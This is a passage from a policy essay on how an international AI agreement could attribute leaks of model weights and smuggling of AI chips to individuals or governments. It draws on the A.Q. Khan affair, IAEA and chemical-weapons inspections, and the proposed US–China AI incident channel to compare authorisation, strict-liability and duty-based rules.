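where L is the average prediction error per token, a word or part of a word. Suppose the error on teacher A's answers falls from 1.2 to 0.7 between the two versions, and the error on teacher B's answers falls from 1.1 to 1.0. A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.1, so the later version probably learned from A. In controlled experiments with 19 distilled models and four candidate teachers, the method was almost perfectly accurate. When the researchers looked at the later version's prediction error alone, they failed completely for two of the three true teachers.

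The experiments covered only the simplest case, a model that learned from a single teacher in the last stage of training. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused a Chinese competitor of distillation, but the code is public, so others can check the results.

Even an accurate statistical test can produce a large share of false accusations when few of the models tested are distilled. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained small comparison models, some distilled and some independent, to calibrate such a test, which caught every distilled model at a false alarm rate of 2%. If an inspectorate applied a test that good to 100 models, five of them distilled, it would expect to catch all five and to accuse about two innocent developers (2% of 95). More than a quarter of its accusations would be wrong, so a positive result would justify further investigation but hardly a public accusation.

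Even a correct match between two models may not be evidence of wrongdoing. When Rawat and colleagues tested QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the best match was DeepSeek's R1, whose licence permits distillation. A model can also learn from another model's text on the web, as DeepSeek says its own did.

### Logs, money and people

Access logs can help identify who copied the weights, because they list which account opened, copied or sent a file, from which machine and when. But the logs belong to the laboratory, which may itself be accused of the leak. The account's owner may also not be the person who used it, since an outsider can steal a password. Badge records can mislead too. In the Google case, a colleague scanned Linwei Ding's badge to make him appear to be at work.

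Engineers can make logs harder to falsify by adding to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that altering an old entry creates a mismatch with the later codes. If the laboratory sends the latest code to an outside body every day, it cannot secretly rewrite its logs after an accusation. It can still turn off logging on one machine. The gap would look suspicious, but RAND, an American research institute, warns that AI developers will find it very hard to avoid significant security gaps, so some honest laboratories will have gaps in their logs too.

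Payments can show who profited and sometimes on whose behalf they acted. Money that reaches a state treasury suggests that officials approved the deal. But the trail often stops early. Greg Lui, a Californian, is accused of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million. The payments to his company came from two Malaysian shipping companies, which did not identify the final customer. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest checking whether an organisation's cash flows add up. They concede that the organisation could forge the documents, though this is riskier if its staff can report the forgery to outsiders.

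Private messages are often the best evidence about the people directly involved. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) covers one set of such messages. But smugglers' messages may not reveal who is behind their customer, because the smugglers may not know. Intelligence agencies can intercept communications further up the chain, and Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. Other countries cannot easily check an intercept, though, and the agency that made it may refuse to discuss it, as American officials did after the krytron arrest of 1984.

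Baker and colleagues see more promise in human sources, because a large project is hard to keep secret. By their count, 287 people contributed to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They propose regular private meetings between employees and inspectors, and rewards for reporting violations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that whistleblowers are likely to report hidden chip stockpiles, because governments would sign such an agreement only if many people were already worried about AI.

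This reasoning applies much better to a secret data centre than to a leak, because one employee can copy a model and two people can agree to approve it. Pakistan's inner nuclear circle was also tiny, and none of its members has produced an order for Khan's exports. Baker and colleagues themselves warn that a violator might involve only a small, closely watched group, and that AI will probably reduce the number of staff a project needs. Interviews are more useful for narrow questions, such as who unlocked a door, because inspectors can compare the answers with records.

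### What would suggest that a government approved?

Investigators are unlikely to find a written order, so they have to rely on indirect signs of authority, such as the use of state resources. Military planes, official passports and guarded buildings are hard to obtain without help from someone in government. But they are weak evidence when there is another explanation for their use, as with the Pakistani planes that were already flying to North Korea to collect missiles. State resources would be much stronger evidence if the person using them had no ordinary reason to, for example if a diplomatic courier carried a laboratory's hard drive.

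Official protection, such as the tip-off Khan's people received before the 2000 search, is another sign of government involvement. But it can come from officials well below the leadership, and governments also protect people for other reasons, as Washington did with the Tinners.

Another leak after a warning is the best evidence of toleration, because it shows that officials knew. Suppose, with invented figures, that a second leak within a year is 60% likely if a government tolerates the trade, 15% likely if it is competently trying to stop it, and 50% likely if it is trying but is bad at it. Someone who thought toleration and competent effort equally likely would raise the probability of toleration from 50% to 80% after a second leak. Someone who thought toleration and incompetent effort equally likely would raise it only to about 55%. The warning also has to be specific, such as a list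 of serial numbers, because a government told only that "your scientists are selling secrets" could look in the wrong place.

Leaders may prefer not to receive such a warning. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under American export rules, an exporter must ask questions when a deal shows suspicious signs and cannot "self-blind" by avoiding the answers. An agreement could hold governments to the same standard, so that deliberate ignorance would count as knowledge.

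Whether a government lets outsiders question the culprit and see the evidence is more informative than how it treats the culprit, because a government that had approved the leak would be taking a serious risk by allowing such access. People notice the culprit's treatment most, but it is easy to misread. Khan's pardon proved little, and a harsh sentence would have proved little too, because a guilty government might want to silence its agent.

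### An employee copies the weights

Suppose an AI agreement requires its members to protect the weights of their most capable models. A laboratory funded mostly by country A's government trains such a model. Six months later, a company in country B starts selling access to a very similar one, and A's government announces that a laboratory employee copied the weights.

The company in B might say that it distilled the model through an ordinary customer account, which might only breach the laboratory's terms of service, whereas copying would mean a failure at the laboratory. To test this claim, inspectors could send the laboratory's secret prompt to the company's model. If the model gave the strange answer, copying would be much more likely, because a distiller collecting ordinary answers would hardly ever come across that one. Inspectors would first have to rule out that someone at the laboratory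 had passed on the prompt. If the model did not give the strange answer, further training might have erased it, and only the company's weights, which country B would have to hand over, could settle the matter.

The path of a leaked model would be short. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. The logs might show the transfer and the account responsible. Because A would be supplying this evidence against its own employee, inspectors would look for support elsewhere, such as payments from the company in B or messages kept by that company's staff.

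Government funding would be very weak evidence that A had authorised the leak, because many governments pay for laboratories without directing everything their employees do. The laboratory might still count in law as an organ of the state, and the employee's acts could then count as A's even if he had broken the rules. To find out who made the decision, inspectors would ask whether A had received anything from B in return, as Pakistan received missiles from North Korea, and whether anyone had given the employee access he did not need for his job. A's claim of theft would be much more believable if it handed over complete logs and let inspectors interview the employee alone. Otherwise, inspectors would probably know who had copied the model but not whether it was theft, carelessness or a favour to B.

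### Ten thousand chips go missing

Suppose inspectors find that 10,000 of the 50,000 chips at a declared data centre are missing. If the chips are registered, the inspectors can list the missing serial numbers and so show where those chips came from. The operator might say that the chips broke. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate the data centre would lose about 225 chips a year, and losing 10,000 would take about 44 years.

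Moving the chips would leave far more evidence than copying a file. At eight chips to a server, the missing equipment fills 1,250 servers weighing more than 100 tonnes in total. The site's gate cameras should have recorded the lorries needed to move them. If the chips were running at around 700 watts each, the site's electricity use would have dropped by at least seven megawatts on the day they stopped, which would help to date the removal. Location checks would show when each chip last replied. If the missing chips were still replying from the declared site, somebody must have extracted their keys or interfered with the timing, which few smugglers have the skill to do.

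Whistleblowers would be more useful here than with the copied weights. Removing that many servers takes technicians, drivers and guards, who might talk or contradict one another in interviews. Inspectors would have a good chance of finding out who had organised it. A low-ranking insider could hardly have done it alone, but the site's director could have, much as Khan could move machines past guards he paid himself.

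The best evidence of official approval would be where the chips went. At the price in Lui's case, where 27 servers cost about $7.6 million, 1,250 servers would be worth about $350 million. If a foreign buyer had paid that sum into the director's accounts, the obvious explanation would be private crime, with negligence by his superiors. If the chips were running in a military building in the same country, it would be hard to believe that no official had approved the move. An unmarked warehouse would be harder to interpret. It would need at least seven megawatts, so someone at the electricity company must have approved the connection, but that would not show that the government had approved a breach of an international agreement.

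If the chips never turned up, inspectors would have to judge the government by its response. They could give it the 10,000 serial numbers and ask for the gate footage, the electricity records and access to the director. A government that had been robbed would have reason to want the chips back, so it would be strange if it showed no interest in finding them.

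## What should an AI agreement do when a government blames an insider?

When a government blames an insider, the other members of an AI agreement will probably have to respond before they know whether the story is true, and they may never find out. Under an authorisation rule, they would punish a government only if somebody proved that it had approved the leak. Under strict liability, they would hold it responsible for any leak from its territory. Under a duty rule, they would require every government to prevent, report and investigate leaks and to give outsiders access, and would penalise any government that didn't. The duty rule handles the Khan affair best and is fairest to a state that was robbed, but it needs somebody independent to judge whether a government has done enough.

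### Testing the three rules

A rule that blames a government only if it is shown to have authorised a leak would have cleared both the Netherlands, where Khan took Urenco's centrifuge designs, and Pakistan, which is suspected of backing his exports. Nobody thinks the Dutch wanted Khan to take the designs, and no order from a Pakistani leader has come to light. Governments would accept this rule more readily than the alternatives because it could not punish them for an employee's crime. But it would also reward a guilty government for hiding or destroying evidence. Khan advised his staff not to keep incriminating papers, and Pakistan kept him away from foreign investigators. Under this rule, both steps would have helped protect Pakistan from blame.

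Strict liability removes the need to prove intent, and it works reasonably well for satellites. Under a 1972 UN convention, a country that launches an object into space must pay for the damage it does on the ground, even if nobody was careless. When a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million for the clean-up, and in 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. Everyone knew whose satellite it was, and Canada could add up the bills. Strict liability would be harder to apply to a leaked AI model, because the model's origin may be uncertain and nobody can put a price on what its new owners might do with it.

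Strict liability gives odd results when applied to Khan's exports. Pakistan would be liable for the machines that left KRL, but Malaysia and Turkey would be liable for the parts that workshops there made for Libya. Members could instead hold the technology's country of origin liable. The Netherlands would then be liable for Pakistan's enrichment plant, and perhaps for Iran's, where inspectors recognised a modified Dutch design.

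Strict liability also discourages honesty. Suppose every leak carries a penalty of 100 units, and outsiders discover 30% of the leaks that governments do not report. Reporting a leak costs 100 units for certain, while hiding it costs 30 on average, so a government that cares only about the penalty will hide it. Reporting pays only if

penalty for a reported leak < chance of discovery × penalty for a concealed leak.

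If the penalty for concealing a leak is 100 units and the chance of discovery is 30%, the penalty for a reported leak has to be under 30 units to make reporting the better choice. Thefts of model weights may be much harder to discover. If the chance is only 5%, the penalty for a reported leak has to be under 5 units, unless members raise the penalty for concealment well above 100.

Under a duty rule, members judge a government by conduct that outsiders can observe. Pakistan let Khan pay the guards who were supposed to watch his laboratory. It detained and questioned his staff but prosecuted nobody, and it refused foreigners any access to him. Members could therefore have penalised Pakistan in 2006, when it declared the matter closed, without deciding what any general had known. The Dutch would have faced a smaller penalty for letting Khan, then an uncleared employee, into the Almelo plant.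 They did at least prosecute him, although his conviction was later overturned.

| Rule | Pakistan, after Khan's exports | The Netherlands, after Khan's theft | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | No penalty | No penalty | Rewards destroying evidence |
| Strict liability | Liable for what left KRL, but not for parts made abroad | Liable | Rewards concealing leaks |
| Duties | Penalty for weak controls and for refusing access | Smaller penalty for weak security | A guilty government can go through the motions |

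The International Court of Justice applied something close to a duty rule in its first case. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, and 44 men died. The court never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania had watched the channel so closely that it must have known about the mines, and it had warned nobody. The judges added that when a state controls the territory, its accuser may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. The ruling was hard to enforce, and Albania did not settle the compensation until the 1990s.

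The main objection to a duty rule is that a government could approve a leak, report it promptly and put a willing scapegoat on trial. Khan's broadcast shows how easily a government can stage the public part of this. Compliance with the duty to give access is harder to fake, because inspectors would question the scapegoat in private and compare his answers with records. An agreement should still keep a heavier penalty for governments that authorise or acquiesce in a leak, for the rare case in which somebody proves it.

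The duties should also bind the country where the technology turns up, which in the chip-smuggling cases is China. A member that found smuggled chips or stolen weights on its territory would have to report them, stop anyone from using them and help inspectors trace how they got there.

### How earlier inspection powers fared

The IAEA can ask for a special inspection when it is not satisfied with a member's explanations, but it has rarely done so. In 1992 Romania's new government invited one, and inspectors confirmed that scientists under the former dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, had secretly separated a small amount of plutonium. The IAEA's board reported the breach to the Security Council for information only, and Romania escaped punishment. The new government had blamed its predecessor and proved its claim by letting inspectors in. This was an easy case, though, because Romania's new leaders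 had good reason to expose the old ones.

In February 1993, the IAEA asked North Korea to let inspectors see two sites that they suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board referred the matter to the Security Council, but a 1994 deal between the United States and North Korea postponed the inspection, and it never took place. The refusal strengthened suspicions about North Korea's programme, but North Korea faced few consequences because the United States wanted a wider bargain, much as it later wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

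The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has stronger rules. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. It must let inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, although it may cover up sensitive equipment. The convention's Executive Council can block a request only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Yet no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A search that found nothing would have embarrassed the accuser and helped the accused, and the accused could have demanded an inspection in return. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by requiring an inspection after every reported leak, so that no government would have to make an accusation first.

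The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, has done better at naming culprits. The Security Council created a joint UN–OPCW investigation into Syria in 2015, but Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself. In April 2020 its team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah three years earlier. Syria had refused to cooperate and the team had no written order, but it reasoned that such attacks would have needed orders from the higher military command. The team has not blamed the government for every attack. In 2024 it found the Islamic State group responsible for a mustard gas attack on another town.

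That reasoning works for bombing raids because private individuals do not have air forces. It would be weaker for an AI leak, since one employee can copy a model. The penalty was also mild. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, and Russia blocked any stronger response from the Security Council.

From 2009, the UN's panel of experts on North Korea documented how the country evaded sanctions, naming ships, front companies and banks. But the Security Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, while the panel was investigating North Korean arms shipments to Russia, and the panel closed at the end of April. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, later set up their own monitoring team. It can publish the same kind of evidence, but Russia and China can more easily dismiss its findings as the work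 of one side.

### What the AI proposals and the incident channel offer

The most detailed published treaty proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on challenge inspections, interviews with researchers, and whistleblowers. It would also ban any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s outside monitored facilities. This would make smuggling much easier to deal with, because whoever held 10,000 unmonitored chips would be in breach however the chips got there, and inspectors would not have to prove who ordered the smuggling.

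The proposal is less suited to leaks of model weights. Its nonproliferation measures are mainly for states outside the agreement, and its main concern among members is secret state-backed projects. A careless member whose employee sells a model fits neither description. The enforcement measures, which run from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting a project, are meant for a "rogue actor" working towards superintelligence, and would be excessive against a government that had only guarded its laboratories badly. The agreement's governing council would also initially consist of the United States and China, and is unlikely to find either of them at fault.

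*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies more on deterrence. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The paper also treats keeping advanced chips and weights away from terrorists as a shared interest of the great powers. Sabotage is quick because it needs no tribunal, but nobody would correct a government that blamed the wrong state.

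The United States and China have agreed to something much more modest. In May 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In September the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Their announcements used almost the same words, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

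The two sides may disagree about which threats are serious enough to report. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes an unresolved dispute over who decides this, with Beijing unwilling to let one side set the threshold. On 17 November, just before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. After the meeting, Bessent announced an agreement on a different subject, that humans should take part in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

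The best-known model for the channel is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987 to exchange notices about their weapons. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, argues that this arrangement only partly suits AI. The American and Soviet governments owned their missiles and knew what was happening to them, whereas private companies own the leading AI models. Some recent hacking incidents came to light only because the companies reported them, and without those reports Washington would have had no warning to pass on.

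Reporting leaks could still become one of the better uses of the proposed US-China channel. Bessent said the talks behind it covered uncontrolled AI agents and the use of AI by non-state groups for cyber or biological attacks, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). Neither government wants such groups to have stolen weights, so both would gain from an early warning. Messages would also be dated, so a government that had received a list of stolen chips' serial numbers could not later say it had never heard of the theft. The channel is less likely to help with chip smuggling, because the two sides kept export controls out of the talks that led to it, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

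### Access, proof and penalties

An AI agreement would first need a standing panel to establish the facts. Russia ended two UN investigations by vetoing their renewal, so the panel's mandate should continue until members vote to end it. The panel should adopt findings by majority, exclude citizens of the accused and accusing states, and have no power over penalties. Members could then disagree about how to respond without disputing what had happened.

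The panel would need access to suspects in private, within a fixed time and on a limited list of subjects. A suspect should be able to refuse to answer, as in most criminal courts, but his government should not be able to stop him from talking. An agreement could therefore forbid members from pardoning a suspect, or releasing him from prosecution, until the panel has had the chance to interview him. Under that rule, Musharraf could still have spared Khan a trial, but not in exchange for Khan's silence towards foreigners.

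The amount of proof should depend on the penalty. Let *p* be the probability that a government is guilty, *B* the benefit of acting against a guilty government, and *H* the harm of acting against an innocent one. Acting is worthwhile if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means that

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

The table applies this formula to three responses, with invented figures.

| Response | Harm if innocent (*H*) | Benefit if guilty (*B*) | Probability needed |
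|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the site and interview the suspect | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Impose a fixed penalty for neglecting a duty | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Cut off the country's supply of advanced chips | 45 | 5 | 90% |

"Guilty" means something different in each row. An inspection requires only suspicion that a leak happened. The fixed penalty requires proof that the government neglected a duty, and the chip embargo requires proof that it authorised or tolerated the leak. It is practically certain that Pakistan refused access, because its own foreign ministry announced the refusal. On the evidence that has come out since, the panel could have imposed the fixed penalty but would have been well short of 90% confident that the government authorised the leak.

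A refusal is stronger evidence of guilt when the panel has asked for less, though members will be tempted to treat any refusal as a confession. Suppose the panel demands to question a weapons scientist about anything it likes. A guilty government might refuse 90% of the time and an innocent one 70%, since both have secrets to protect. If members had put the probability of guilt at 50%, a refusal would raise it only to about 56%. Now suppose the panel asks to question him about one shipment and lets him consult an official in the next room about secrets. A guilty government might refuse 80% of the time and an innocent one 20%, so a refusal would raise the probability from 50% to 80%. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the judges drew no conclusion against it from the refusal.

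Prompt reporting should reduce the penalty sharply, for the reason shown in the earlier calculation. The IAEA set a precedent with Libya as well as Romania. In March 2004 its board found that Libya had broken its safeguards agreement, but praised it for coming forward and, as with Romania, reported the breach to the Security Council only for information. The reduction should shrink with each leak, because otherwise a government could keep selling models and avoid most of the penalty by reporting each sale promptly.

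### Objections

Some governments will reject outside inspectors on principle. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly addresses this worry by letting hosts shield sensitive equipment, and an AI laboratory could similarly let inspectors read its access logs on site without taking copies. An American promise of access would also need a law that binds the laboratories because, as Bessent told Axios, the government's reviews of new models are voluntary.

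Intelligence agencies may worry that an accusation will expose their sources, but they have shared secrets with inspectors before. In February 1993 the IAEA showed its board American satellite photographs of the North Korean waste sites, which helped persuade the board to back the inspection. A panel could accept secret material as a lead and then look for evidence it could publish, but it should not impose a penalty on secret evidence alone. Inspectors can also catch bad intelligence. In March 2003 the IAEA quickly established that letters the United States had given it, which supposedly showed Iraq buying uranium from Niger, were forgeries.

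Unintended false accusations can also be dangerous. Huxiu, citing CNN, reports that in spring 2026 an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran, and American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst realised that the claim was baseless. No panel could work fast enough to prevent such a mistake, but a telephone call through the incident channel might, if the caller had authority to ask about a ship. To discourage deliberate abuse, an AI agreement could copy the chemical weapons convention, which lets its council consider charging a member that requests a frivolous inspection.

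A company whose model weights are stolen might hide the theft even from its own government, because the news could frighten customers and investors. Leniency between governments would not remove that motive. Members would need laws that require laboratories to report thefts, protect employees who report them, and let companies report in confidence at first. The report to the panel could also stay confidential until the panel had finished its work.

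The hardest objection is that powerful states protect their partners. Washington accepted Pakistan's account in 2004 partly because blaming its government would have put American aid at risk. Smaller fixed penalties might have made an honest finding easier to accept. Members could also reverse the veto, so that a penalty takes effect unless they vote to stop it. The Security Council used this method in 2015 when it endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran. Ten years later Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions, and Russia could not veto it. But Russia and China called the step invalid and refused to recognise the sanctions, so the method can prevent a veto without securing cooperation.

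Neither device would have much effect in an agreement whose main members were the United States and China, because no stronger power could enforce a penalty against either. Each would have to rely on steps it could take alone, such as withdrawing chip licences or suspending its own commitments. The panel's findings would then mainly help to limit retaliation. A government that had suffered a theft could show that it had met its duties, which would make it harder for the other side to justify leaving the agreement.
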